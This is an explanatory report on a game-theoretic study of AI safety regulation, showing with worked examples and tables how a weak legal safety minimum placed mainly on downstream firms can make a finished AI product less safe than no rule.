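# The Cornell and Carnegie Mellon model in which weak AI safety rules are worse than none

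## The study and the question of whom AI rules should bind

In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) analyze a mathematical model of two firms, one that builds a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular market. They prove that a legal minimum for safety can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule, if the minimum falls mainly on the second firm and is no higher than the safety the two firms would have reached anyway. They also prove that suitable minimums on both firms can raise the product's safety and both firms' profits compared with having no rule.

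The study uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In this report, the *developer* (the study's "generalist") is the firm that builds the general-purpose model and moves first, and the *specialist* (the study's "domain specialist") is the firm that adapts it. A *floor* is a legal minimum for safety. The *unregulated level* is the safety of the finished product when there is no floor, and a floor at or below that level is *weak*. A floor *backfires* when it leads to a less safe product than no floor would.

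A weak floor requires no more than the firms were already delivering. In the simulations, very low floors change neither firm's behavior, but weak floors closer to the unregulated level can be worse than having no floor.

### From general-purpose model to finished product

Many firms that sell AI products adapt a large model that a big AI company has already built, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, rather than train their own. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for Fast Company Middle East, Benjamin Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' clinical notes. The company adapts a developer's general-purpose model for use in a clinic, partly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on material from the field.

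Both firms can improve safety, but in different ways. Laufer says the developer makes choices about training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation. These affect, for example, whether the model produces hateful or dangerous text for anyone who asks, and what buyers learn about its weaknesses. The medical software company makes choices about clinical validation, fine-tuning procedures, human review and error monitoring. It has the doctors and patient notes needed to find out whether the software tends to leave drug allergies out of its summaries.

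Neither firm can easily take over the other's share of the safety work. The developer cannot foresee every clinical use of a model that it also sells to banks and law firms, and the medical company will struggle to spot existing vulnerabilities in a model it did not train.

In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's work to a base camp on a mountain. Specialists in healthcare, law and finance start from the same camp, and each climbs as far towards safety and performance as its own market makes worthwhile. A higher camp leaves them less to climb. The developer and each specialist share the revenue from the finished product, so each gains from safety work the other has paid for, at least to the extent that customers will pay for safety.

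### One firm, the other, both or neither

A lawmaker who wants safer clinical software must decide whom the rules should bind, and the authors acknowledge reasonable arguments for every answer.

The case for binding the specialist is that it is among the last to work on the product before a patient or customer uses it, and that it knows what the product is for. Risks vary greatly by use. The first preprint of the study, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), points out that worries about a chatbot in a medical screening tool may not apply to similar technology in a grammar checker. A rule on uses can be strict for the first and light for the second. But such a rule may burden what the preprint calls the "little guy", and so slow the adoption of AI and the growth that comes with it. It may also miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over how the technology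 develops.

Rules that bind the developer apply to those firms. A developer acts early, and its choices help or hinder everyone who builds on its model. Some problems, such as toxic or stereotyped text, can appear in many products, and it seems wasteful to have every specialist fix them separately. But a law that binds only the developer risks giving what the authors call a "free pass" to specialists who profit from dangerous uses of a model that is sound enough in itself.

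The argument for binding both firms rests on the division of labour in the clinical example. If each firm can do safety work that the other cannot, a rule on only one of them leaves part of that work to goodwill and market pressure. Binding both would require more supervision, especially if the state writes separate requirements for medicine, law and finance.

Yildirim (2026) reports in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* that one camp in the American debate argues for something close to binding neither firm. Its members want the lightest possible federal rules because they think AI companies must innovate as fast as they can if the United States is to win a race with China. A lawmaker might also reason that the market already rewards some safety, since customers avoid products that harm them. The model allows for this, and in the cases that matter most for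 the study, both firms spend money on safety even though no law requires it.

Legislators have had to decide whom AI rules should bind. Colorado's AI Act, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047, which did not become law, all distinguish those who build models from those who use them. They draw the distinction differently. The EU act relies partly on the amount of computation used to build a model, while the Californian bill had provisions about the money spent on building one.

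Laufer complains that people usually debate which single firm is best placed to prevent harm, as though the other firm would go on behaving as before. The Fast Company Middle East article compares the problem to food safety. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duty on the big suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own controls, knowing that someone would check each delivery. Whether diners end up safer depends on how much the suppliers cut their controls and how much the restaurants add, which the text of the law does not show. The study models the same problem in a way that allows an exact answer.

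### The authors and the history of the paper

Laufer did the work as a doctoral student in information science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus. Laufer is now a senior applied scientist at Microsoft, according to the company's profile page, *Benjamin Laufer*. Jon Kleinberg, one of Laufer's two doctoral advisers, is a professor of computer science and information science at Cornell. Hoda Heidari is an assistant professor in ethics and computational technologies at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

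The three had already built a simpler version of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, which Laufer presented at a conference in Singapore in May 2024, a developer and a specialist agree on how to divide the revenue, then invest one after the other in performance, the only quality in the model. That version has no regulator. The later study adds safety as a second quality and a regulator that can set minimum safety levels.

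In the first preprint, released in March 2025, Laufer and colleagues proved that floors can backfire in a simplified game where safety is the only quality, and used numerical examples to examine safety and performance together. In the second version, released on 17 June 2025, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) extended the proof to games with both qualities. They also revised the abstract's description of the weak rule that backfires, changing "imposed only on the domain specialists" to say "predominantly" instead of "only". The new wording is more accurate because a floor on the specialist can still backfire when the developer has a low floor of its own. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in the model.

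In a CV from January 2026, Laufer (2026) lists a talk on the paper in Pittsburgh in November 2025, at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, and describes the paper as under revision for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, also included *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* in its 2025 listings. PNAS published the final version on 20 July 2026.

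That version is more guarded. The authors added a paragraph of caveats to the introduction and a remark that the band of floors that backfire "can be narrow". Readers who know the argument only from the 2025 preprints may think this band is wider than the authors now suggest.

### What kind of evidence a model gives

The authors modeled what each firm wants and what its efforts cost, then worked out how such firms would act under different minimum safety standards. They state that no data underlie the work, and they did not observe any firm cutting its safety budget. They used a model because there were few AI safety rules in force whose effects they could measure, and trying out each possible rule on a real industry would be prohibitive.

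Laufer and colleagues call their findings "existence results", meaning proofs that something can happen under stated conditions. They say the numerical examples and charts are "not calibrated measurements of contemporary regulation". Calibrating a model means setting its numbers from real data, such as what a medical software firm spends on clinical validation and how many more customers it wins by doing so. They have not done this for any market or law. They add that the model is too abstract to guide a choice between, say, taxes and product liability.

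An existence result is still useful. A single valid counterexample shows that a safety minimum below current practice can, as a matter of logic, be worse than useless, which many people would deny without much thought. Anyone who still believes that such a minimum can't do harm in the AI industry now has to explain how the industry differs from the model. The authors place their study in a tradition of such results, including Braess's paradox, the finding that a new road can make every driver's journey longer. The paradox gives planners something to check for when they build roads, but it doesn't mean that cities should stop building them.

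The proof in the PNAS paper applies to every game in a broad family in which costs rise with the square of effort and both firms would invest in safety and performance without any law. In each of these games, at least one weak floor backfires. The proof does not estimate how often real legislators would set such a floor, or how much safety would be lost if they did. Both estimates would require data from actual firms.

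### Payoffs, best responses and working backwards

The rest of the argument uses some basic game theory. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare defines a game by its players, the strategies available to each of them, and a *payoff* for each player, which is a number for how well that player does under each combination of choices. In this study, a firm's payoff, which the authors call utility, is its share of the revenue minus what it spent. A firm here cares about safety only so far as safety brings in revenue or the law requires it.

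A player's *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others do. It answers the question "Given the opponents' strategies, what would you do?" (notes for the same course, MIT OpenCourseWare, 2018). In some games the players choose at the same time, like a goalkeeper and a striker at a penalty kick. In others, one player moves first and the second sees the move before choosing. The AI game is sequential, since a specialist can examine a model before deciding how much work to put into it.

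Solving a sequential game starts with the last move. In a toy version of the clinical case, with invented payoffs in millions of dollars, the developer chooses between thorough and basic safety work. The specialist sees the result and then decides whether to pay for extra checks.

| Developer's safety work | Specialist's extra checks | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Yes | 6 | 3 |
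| Thorough | No | 3 | 4 |
| Basic | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| Basic | No | 2 | 1 |

The specialist moves last, so the analysis starts with its decision. After thorough work by the developer, the specialist receives 3 with extra checks and 4 without, so it skips them. After basic work, it receives 2 with the checks and 1 without, so it adds them. The developer anticipates these choices and does basic work, which gives it a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for thorough work. The specialist then adds the checks and receives 2.

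Both firms would rather be in the top row, where they earn 6 and 3, but they cannot get there by talking. The specialist could promise to run the extra checks if the developer does thorough work, but once that work is finished, the specialist earns another million by breaking the promise. The developer foresees this and ignores the promise. Game theorists call the result a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a set of plans in which every player makes a best response at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This excludes promises and threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

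In the study, the regulator first announces the floors. The developer then picks its levels of safety and performance from a continuous range, and the specialist builds on them. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. To solve the game, the authors find the specialist's best response to every starting point under a given floor, then find the starting point that pays the developer most given those responses. A floor on the specialist removes some of its options at the last move, and the developer knows which ones before it spends anything.

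## The model: two firms, a safety level and a legal minimum

Each firm in the study picks a point on a continuous scale, rather than one of two options as in the toy game above. Its payoff follows from revenue and cost, whereas the toy game's payoffs were made up. The simplest version is the safety-only game that Laufer and colleagues solved in their first preprint. It leaves out performance (how well the product does its job), and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

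The model represents safety as a single number. It starts at zero, the developer raises it to β0, and the specialist then raises it to β1, the safety level of the finished product. In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues count as safety work anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters, research into unsafe uses, or further training that stops a model from producing hateful text. Using one scale for all of this is a drastic simplification, since a program that sometimes drops an allergy from a patient's summary could have the same safety level as one that sometimes leaks the patient's records. The scale also has no natural unit, so a level of 0.5 does not mean that a product is half safe.

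### The order of play

The game has four steps.

1. The regulator announces two floors: θG for the developer's model and θD for the specialist's finished product. Either can be zero.
2. The developer walks away or builds a model with a safety level β0 of at least θG.
3. The specialist examines the model, then walks away or brings the product to a safety level β1 of at least θD. It cannot go below β0.
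4. The product goes on sale and the firms divide the revenue. The developer receives a fraction δ, the revenue share, and the specialist keeps the rest, 1 − δ.

The regulator sets the floors, which the firms take as given. It has no payoff and makes no further moves. Laufer and colleagues write that a firm below its floor faces a penalty, but the equations contain no fine. Instead, a firm either meets its floor or leaves the market. The model also assumes that no firm cheats and that everyone knows whether a product complies.

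Because β1 cannot be lower than β0, the specialist can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo it. In a footnote to the second preprint, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model for performance can damage its safety in practice, especially when anyone can download the model, but their game leaves this out.

Abandoning the product leaves both firms with nothing. Without a legal minimum, neither has any reason to do so, because a firm can spend nothing on safety and still collect its share of the product's earnings. A legal minimum can change that, since it forces a firm to spend money on safety or give up the product.

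### What each firm earns

In the safety-only game, the payoffs are:

Developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

The first term in each line is the firm's share of the revenue, and the second is what it spent on safety. The product earns r for each unit of safety it ends up with. c0 and c1 set how expensive safety work is for the developer and the specialist, respectively.

The revenue formula rests on strong assumptions about buyers. Buyers can tell a safer product from a less safe one, and they pay more for it or buy more of it. Equal increases in safety add equal revenue, so a step from 0.9 to 1 adds as much as a step from 0 to 0.1. Buyers pay nothing for a product with no safety, and they don't care which firm made it safer. Harm to other people affects neither firm's payoff unless it puts buyers off.

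Costs grow with the square of the work. Laufer and colleagues chose this form because they think improvement should become more expensive the further a firm goes. If c0 is 1, the developer pays 0.0625 to get from 0 to 0.25, and three times as much, 0.1875, to get from 0.25 to 0.5. A medical software company might see the same pattern, because a few obvious fixes remove the most common errors and each rarer error then takes longer to find. The square also avoids the problem that would arise if every unit of safety cost the same and earned the same, when a firm would either do no safety work or never stop.

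The specialist pays only for the distance it adds, β1 − β0, and its costs start from the bottom of the curve wherever the developer stopped, so splitting the work is cheaper. If c0 and c1 both equal 1, one firm working alone would spend 0.25 to bring a product to 0.5. Two firms that each covered half the distance would spend 0.0625 each, or 0.125 in total.

### Where the firms stop without a floor

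The specialist moves last, so the solution starts there. By that point β0 is fixed. One more small unit of safety earns the specialist (1 − δ)r, however safe the product already is. The cost of that unit rises with the distance the specialist has already added, and calculus gives it as 2c1(β1 − β0) per unit. The specialist keeps going until the two are equal:

β1 − β0 = (1 − δ)r / (2c1)

The developer's level β0 does not appear on the right-hand side. Whether the developer was thorough or careless, the specialist adds the same amount.

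The developer can work this out in advance. It knows that the product will end up a fixed distance above wherever it stops, so each unit it adds to its own model becomes one more unit in the finished product. That unit earns the developer δr and costs it 2c0β0. Setting the two equal gives:

β0 = δr / (2c0)

The unregulated level is the sum of the two contributions, δr/(2c0) + (1 − δ)r/(2c1).

The example used in the rest of the argument sets c0, c1 and r to 1 and δ to one half. The developer then stops at 0.25, and the specialist adds another 0.25, bringing the finished product to 0.5. The product earns 0.5, which the firms split equally. Each firm receives 0.25 and has spent 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875. If one unit of money were $10 million, the product would bring in $5 million and each firm would make a profit of $1.875 million.

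The table shows what would happen if the developer stopped somewhere else and the specialist responded as well as it could.

| Developer's level (β0) | Finished product (β1) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.165 | 0.1125 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

The developer does best at 0.25. If it cut its work to 0.1, the specialist would not make up the difference, so the product would be 0.15 less safe and the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. Without a floor, only that loss keeps the developer from cutting its safety budget.

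The specialist would like the developer to go much further, because the specialist shares the extra revenue and pays none of the extra cost. At 0.25, a little more work by the developer would bring in revenue at a rate of 1 and add costs at a rate of only 0.5. The developer receives half of that revenue, which only covers the extra cost, so it gains nothing by continuing, although the two firms together would be richer. The same is true of the specialist at its own stopping point.

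The unregulated safety level depends on the market. If buyers cared twice as much about safety, so that r was 2, the developer would reach 0.5 and the product would reach 1. If r stayed at 1 but safety work cost the specialist twice as much, the product would reach only 0.375. Whether a legal minimum is weak or strong depends on these levels. A minimum of 0.6 would be above the unregulated level in the running example but well below it in the market where r is 2, so a lawmaker who sets one minimum for several industries may unknowingly set a weak one in some of them.

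### The earlier model without a regulator

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), an earlier paper by the same authors, had already solved the game without a floor, with performance in place of safety. Its costs can grow with any power of the work greater than 1, and its solution matches the formulas above when the power is 2 and r is 1. With any of these powers, the specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer did. This follows from the assumption that the specialist's cost depends only on the distance it adds.

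The earlier paper was mainly about how the two firms share revenue. When they bargain over the split, each has to consider the other's effort, because a firm that takes nearly all the revenue leaves its partner little reason to improve the product. For example, when the developer's costs are twice the specialist's, a developer that could dictate the terms would keep only two thirds of the revenue, because the specialist would do enough work in return for the other third to justify giving it up. Laufer and colleagues compare this arrangement with Apple's, which lets outside companies write iPhone apps and shares the proceeds with them.

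They also found that, with squared costs, the two firms' combined profit is largest when the developer's share of the revenue is c1/(c0 + c1), so the firm that can improve the product more cheaply receives more. Equal costs give an equal split, which is one reason to use δ = 1/2 in the running example. A different split would not change the safety of that product. If the developer took 80% of the revenue, it would raise safety to 0.4 and the specialist would add 0.1, for the same total of 0.5. But the combined profit would fall from 0.375 to 0.33, because the developer would do most of the work and each further improvement costs it more than the last.

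*Fine-Tuning Games* also covers a developer whose model goes to many specialists in different fields. Laufer and colleagues sort the specialists into contributors, who improve the model before selling it, free-riders, who sell it unchanged, and abstainers, who neither improve nor sell it. In most cases, a specialist's type depends only on whether its share of the revenue would cover the cost of selling the unimproved model, and whether a first small improvement would earn more than it cost. If both are true, the specialist is a contributor. If only the first is true, it is a free-rider, and if neither is true, it is an abstainer. If only the second is true, the specialist is a contributor if some amount of improvement would make the product profitable, and an abstainer otherwise.

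In the safety-only game with squared costs, a specialist with any share of the revenue is always a contributor when there is no legal minimum, because it has no fixed costs and the first small amount of safety work costs almost nothing. In the earlier paper, "free-rider" means only a specialist that adds nothing. In the study of regulation, the developer free rides on a legal minimum by doing less because the specialist will have to do more.

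The later study added safety as a second attribute because a regulator may want to push a technology in a direction other than the most profitable one, and a model with performance alone could not represent that.

### The four regimes

In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues distinguish four regimes by where the two floors stand.

| Regime | Floors | What the firms must do |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | θG = θD = 0 | Nothing |
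| Developer only | θG = θD > 0 | The developer's model must reach the floor |
| Specialist only | θG = 0, θD > 0 | The finished product must reach the floor |
| Both firms | θD > θG > 0 | The developer's model must reach the lower floor and the finished product the higher one |

In the developer-only regime, both floors are set at the same level above zero. The finished product can't be less safe than the model inside it, so once the developer has met its floor, the product's floor requires nothing more of the specialist. In the introduction to the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues instead set θD to zero in this regime, which leads to the same behavior. In both preprints, the line defining the specialist's choice has θG where it should have θD, an error corrected in the PNAS version.

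The effect of a rule on the developer alone follows from the solution without a floor. In the running example, a developer floor of 0.2 changes nothing, because the developer would reach 0.25 without it. A floor of 0.4 forces the developer up to 0.4, and the specialist still adds 0.25, so the product's safety level reaches 0.65. The developer's profit falls to 0.165 and the specialist's rises to 0.2625, as in the fourth row of the table of payoffs. A rule on the developer alone either raises safety or leaves it unchanged, and any increase lowers the developer's profit.

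A rule on the specialist is harder to analyze because it makes the specialist's contribution depend on what the developer did, which was never the case without a floor. The floor θD applies to the finished product, regardless of which firm did the work. If the product must reach 0.6 and the developer has stopped at 0.25, the specialist must add at least 0.35. If the developer has stopped at 0.1, the specialist must add at least 0.5.

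The specialist can walk away, which limits how much safety work the developer can leave to it. Suppose the floor is 1 and the developer does no safety work. The specialist would receive 0.5 in revenue and spend 1 on compliance, so it would abandon the product, and the developer would earn nothing either. Laufer and colleagues note in the second preprint that a specialist may give up because the floor is too high or because the developer has done too little.

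### What the authors built the model for

In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues explain the uses of such a simple model in a passage that did not appear in the preprints. They write that game theorists have historically worked at this level of generality partly to discover and name patterns of behavior. Their examples include the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource overuse it. Both are simple stories about incentives that later shaped theory and measurement.

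They also think such a model can help explain or predict events when there are few real cases to study. They offer it as a source of first principles that later observations can challenge, and they hope it will lead researchers to look for real industries with the same incentives.

That last use would require data that regulators may not have. An inspector who checks finished products for compliance with θD learns β1 but not β0. Two products could both meet a floor of 0.5 even if the developer did half of the safety work on one and none on the other. To tell whether a rule on specialists changed what developers do, someone would have to measure the safety of the general-purpose models, or the money spent on it, before and after the rule.

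The authors left out many features of real regulation to keep the model simple, and they invite others to build versions suited to particular policies. The same mathematics could describe any quality, not just safety, that customers will pay for and a regulator wants more of, provided that one firm starts the work and another finishes it.

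## How a weak rule on the specialist lowers safety

In the safety-only game, a few lines of arithmetic show which floors on the specialist backfire, why, and how much safety the product loses.

A weak floor is one at or below the unregulated level, which is 0.5 in the running example, so a floor of 0.5 is weak and a floor of 0.51 is not. A floor backfires if it leads to a less safe product than no floor would, which Laufer and colleagues write in the first preprint as:

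β1*(θ) < β1*(0)

Here θ is the floor, and the star marks the safety level that results when both firms respond as well as they can.

In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues word the definition in terms of "total investment in safety", which means the safety level β1 in the formulas, though a reader could easily take it to mean money. The difference matters because in the running example, when a floor backfires, the firms spend more on safety in total but make a less safe product.

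Some weak floors do no harm. In the running example a floor of 0.3 changes nothing, while a floor of 0.4 backfires.

### Other things people mean by a weak rule

People also call a law weak when nobody enforces it, it covers few firms, or it requires only paperwork. The model's result concerns a different kind of weakness, and a lawmaker who confuses them could choose the wrong remedy.

The harm depends on enforcement, because every firm in the model either meets its floor or leaves the market. Suppose the specialist could ignore a floor of 0.4 without consequence. It would add its usual 0.25, so a developer that had done no safety work would share the revenue from a product with a safety level of 0.25. The developer's profit would be 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it earns by working as usual. Yildirim writes that developers cut corners "hoping" that downstream companies will make the product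 safe, but in this model, with a floor of 0.4, a developer would stop work only if it put the chance of compliance above five in six. Better enforcement of a badly placed floor can therefore cause the harm.

Whether a floor is weak depends on its height, not on whom it covers. A floor on the specialist alone is narrow, since it leaves the developer free to do as little as it likes, but such a floor still raises the safety of the product when it is set at 0.6.

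The model doesn't apply to laws that only require disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful AI models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A duty to report incidents sets no minimum for β0 or β1, so it isn't a floor. It might still affect safety, for instance by helping buyers recognise safer products, but the backfiring result gives no reason to expect reporting to make products less safe.

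Others use "weak" to mean light-touch. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the word for rules that might be easier to pass than an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Such a rule can still require more than firms do now. A floor that is weak in the PNAS paper's sense can also be a heavy burden. In the running example, the floor of 0.4 costs the specialist almost four fifths of its profit. Yildirim's article misses this by treating "weak" as the opposite of "strict".

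### Why a floor below current practice seems harmless

If only one firm were involved, a law that requires 0.4 would change nothing. Suppose one firm did all the safety work, kept all the revenue and had the same costs as either firm in the example. It would earn β − β², which is highest when β is 0.5, the level the finished product already reaches in the example. A floor of 0.4 would rule out only levels below 0.4, so the firm would stay at 0.5.

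When two firms move in turn, the floor also changes what the specialist would do with a less safe model, say one at 0.1 or zero. The specialist can still raise a model from 0.25 to 0.5, as it did before. Without a floor, it never receives a less safe model, but the developer still considers how it would respond to one, because the developer decides how much work to do by comparing what would happen after each possible amount.

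If the developer is careless, the specialist plans to add only 0.25. That plan keeps the developer working, but a weak floor changes it.

### The specialist has to fill the gap

Without a floor, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer did, so it makes up none of a cut in the developer's work.

Under a floor θD, the specialist adds 0.25 or the distance from β0 to θD, whichever is larger. Once β0 is more than 0.25 below the floor, the specialist must make up any further cut by the developer in full. The table compares the developer's position with no floor and with a floor of 0.4 on the specialist.

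| Developer's level (β0) | Finished product, no floor | Developer's profit, no floor | Finished product, floor of 0.4 | Developer's profit, floor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1475 | 0.4 | 0.1975 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.165 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.1775 | 0.4 | 0.1775 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.185 | 0.45 | 0.185 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

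With no floor, the developer's profit falls steadily as it does less safety work. With the floor, its profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.1775 and then rises. Once the developer's contribution drops below 0.15, the finished product's safety stays at 0.4 and the developer's revenue stays at 0.2. Further cuts only reduce its costs, so its profit is highest when it contributes nothing.

The developer therefore does best either by working as before or by doing nothing, and anything in between leaves it worse off than one of those options. As a regulator raises the floor, the developer's safety work stays at 0.25 and then suddenly drops to zero. In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues chart a similar sudden drop in a game that includes performance as well as safety, and note that it happens at a floor below the level of safety reached without regulation.

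In the model, the developer would always like the specialist to do more safety work, since the developer shares the revenue and pays none of the cost of that work, but it can't make the specialist do it. The floor gives it a way to do so. Laufer, quoted by Yildirim, calls regulation "a tool" that the developer can use to offload the burden of safety.

The specialist might try to stop this by threatening to abandon the product unless the developer does its usual share, but the developer would ignore the threat. By the time the specialist has to decide, the model is finished, and the specialist can either comply and earn 0.04 or walk away and earn nothing, so it complies. Like the specialist's promise in the toy game with the doctors' notes, the threat fails because the specialist wouldn't carry it out.

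The developer free rides on the specialist, who makes up only part of what the developer cuts. The developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero while the specialist's rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so the product's safety falls by 0.1. In the article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer also says that the model maker can cut back by more than the downstream company adds.

The developer accepts a less safe product because it comes out ahead. It gives up 0.05 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs.

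### The example, floor by floor

The next table shows what happens to the two firms as the regulator raises the floor on the specialist and sets none for the developer. The figures are calculated from the formulas in the first preprint, in which Laufer and colleagues report only a few such values.

| Floor on the specialist (θD) | Developer's level (β0) | Specialist adds | Finished product (β1) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
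|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.548 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |

A minimum of 0.3 for the specialist changes nothing, because the developer makes more by continuing to work. If it stopped and let the specialist bring the product to 0.3, its half of the revenue would be 0.15, less than the 0.1875 it already makes.

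At 0.4, the developer stops. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, and the product's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If one unit of money is $10 million, as before, the developer gains $125,000 and the specialist loses $1.475 million. Buyers get a less safe product, and nobody in the model except the developer gains.

The floor also raises total spending on safety. Without it, each firm spends $625,000, for a total of $1.25 million. With the floor, the specialist spends $1.6 million and the developer spends nothing. The firms together spend 28% more on a product that is 20% less safe, because the specialist now does all the safety work and each further step costs it more than the last. A regulator who surveyed specialists would find that their safety budgets had more than doubled, and every product would pass inspection.

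Once the developer has stopped work, the finished product is only as safe as the floor requires. A slightly higher floor gives a slightly safer product, so 0.45 does less harm than 0.4. The worst floor is the lowest one that makes the developer stop. A lawmaker who tightens the rule in small steps therefore sees no change in safety at 0.3, a sharp fall at 0.4, a partial recovery at 0.45, and an improvement on having no rule only at 0.6. A trial that ended at 0.4 would make setting any floor look like a mistake.

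A floor of 0.5 leaves the product exactly as safe as it would be without a rule, but the specialist now does all the work and makes no profit. The two firms' combined profit falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

At 0.6 the rule works, if safety is all that matters. The developer can't stop completely, because a specialist that had to cover the whole distance would spend 0.36 to earn 0.3 and would abandon the product. So the developer does just enough, about 0.052, to keep it in the market. The specialist earns nothing. (The model assumes that a firm stays when it is indifferent. A real developer would have to leave it a little more.)

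The developer still free rides here, doing about a fifth of the safety work it did with no rule. Free riding lowers safety only when the floor is weak, because a higher floor requires the specialist to add more safety work than the developer cuts.

The developer can also benefit from a high floor on the specialist. Its profit keeps rising until the floor reaches about 1.1, then falls. Above 2, no division of the work would let both firms cover their costs, so the product disappears. In the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues note that rules on specialists alone often leave the developer better off, because it can use them to squeeze the specialist. A developer that lobbied for strict rules on how others use its model could be acting entirely in its own interest.

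### Where 0.375 comes from

The developer stops work when doing nothing earns more than working as usual. If it does nothing, the specialist brings the product to θD and the developer receives half of the revenue, θD/2. If it works as usual, it earns 0.1875. Doing nothing is better when:

θD/2 > 0.1875, or θD > 0.375

The developer is indifferent when the floor is exactly 0.375. Just above that, the product's safety level drops from 0.5 to just over 0.375, a fall of nearly 25% and the largest in this example. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no floor.

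This threshold can be derived without the profit figures. In the unregulated game, the developer's work raises the product's safety by 0.25, brings the developer 0.125 in revenue and costs it 0.0625, half of that revenue. The cost is always half of the revenue when costs are squared. The developer works until the last unit of safety costs as much as it earns, and the cost per unit rises steadily from zero, so the average cost is half of the final one. Abandoning the work therefore pays if the developer loses less than half of the revenue, which happens when the specialist has to replace more than half of the missing safety, or 0.125. Safety in the unregulated game is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

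The same rule holds with other costs and revenues, as long as the developer does no more than half of the safety work without regulation. The harmful floors are then those below the unregulated level by less than half of the developer's usual contribution, or δr/(4c0). If the developer does more than half, the specialist would abandon the product under some of these floors if the developer did nothing, and the arithmetic is more complicated.

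### A larger revenue share makes the fall larger

The harm a weak floor can do depends largely on the developer's share of the revenue, δ, because the developer's contribution grows with that share. If c0, c1 and r stay at 1, the unregulated safety level is 1/2 for every δ, and the developer contributes δ/2 of it. For any δ up to one half, the harmful floors extend below the unregulated level by half the developer's contribution, so they run from 1/2 − δ/4 to 1/2. Safety can therefore fall by at most δ/4, which is a fraction δ/2 of the unregulated level.

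| Developer's revenue share (δ) | Developer's level with no floor | Harmful floors lie between | Largest fall in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.475 and 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.4375 and 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 and 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | about 0.304 and 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | about 0.291 and 0.5 | 42% |

These figures are also calculated from the formulas. In the last two rows, the developer can't drop to zero under every floor in the band, because the specialist's share of the revenue is too small to pay for all of the work. The developer keeps doing a little, and the band starts slightly above 1/2 − δ/4.

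Laufer and colleagues report the same pattern from their charts in the first preprint. When most of the revenue goes to the specialist, the band of harmful floors is narrow and the fall in safety is small. Both are larger when the developer takes more. Under the formulas, the trend reverses when the developer takes nearly all the revenue. With 99% going to the developer, the band starts at about 0.325 instead of 0.291, because a specialist with 1% of the revenue will drop out before it takes on much extra work.

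The band "can be narrow", according to the PNAS paper, and in this game its width depends on the developer's share of the revenue. If the developer receives a tenth, a floor does harm only when it is set within 5% of current practice, and the harm is slight. If the developer receives half, even a floor set 20% below current practice does considerable harm.

### The theorem and its proof

The running example uses convenient numbers, and a sceptic might suspect that it was picked to make the point. In the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring doesn't depend on them. Take any safety-only game with squared costs in which safety earns some revenue and each firm receives part of it. In every such game, there is a floor on the specialist, above zero and below the unregulated level, that backfires. (The PNAS paper extends the result to games that include performance.)

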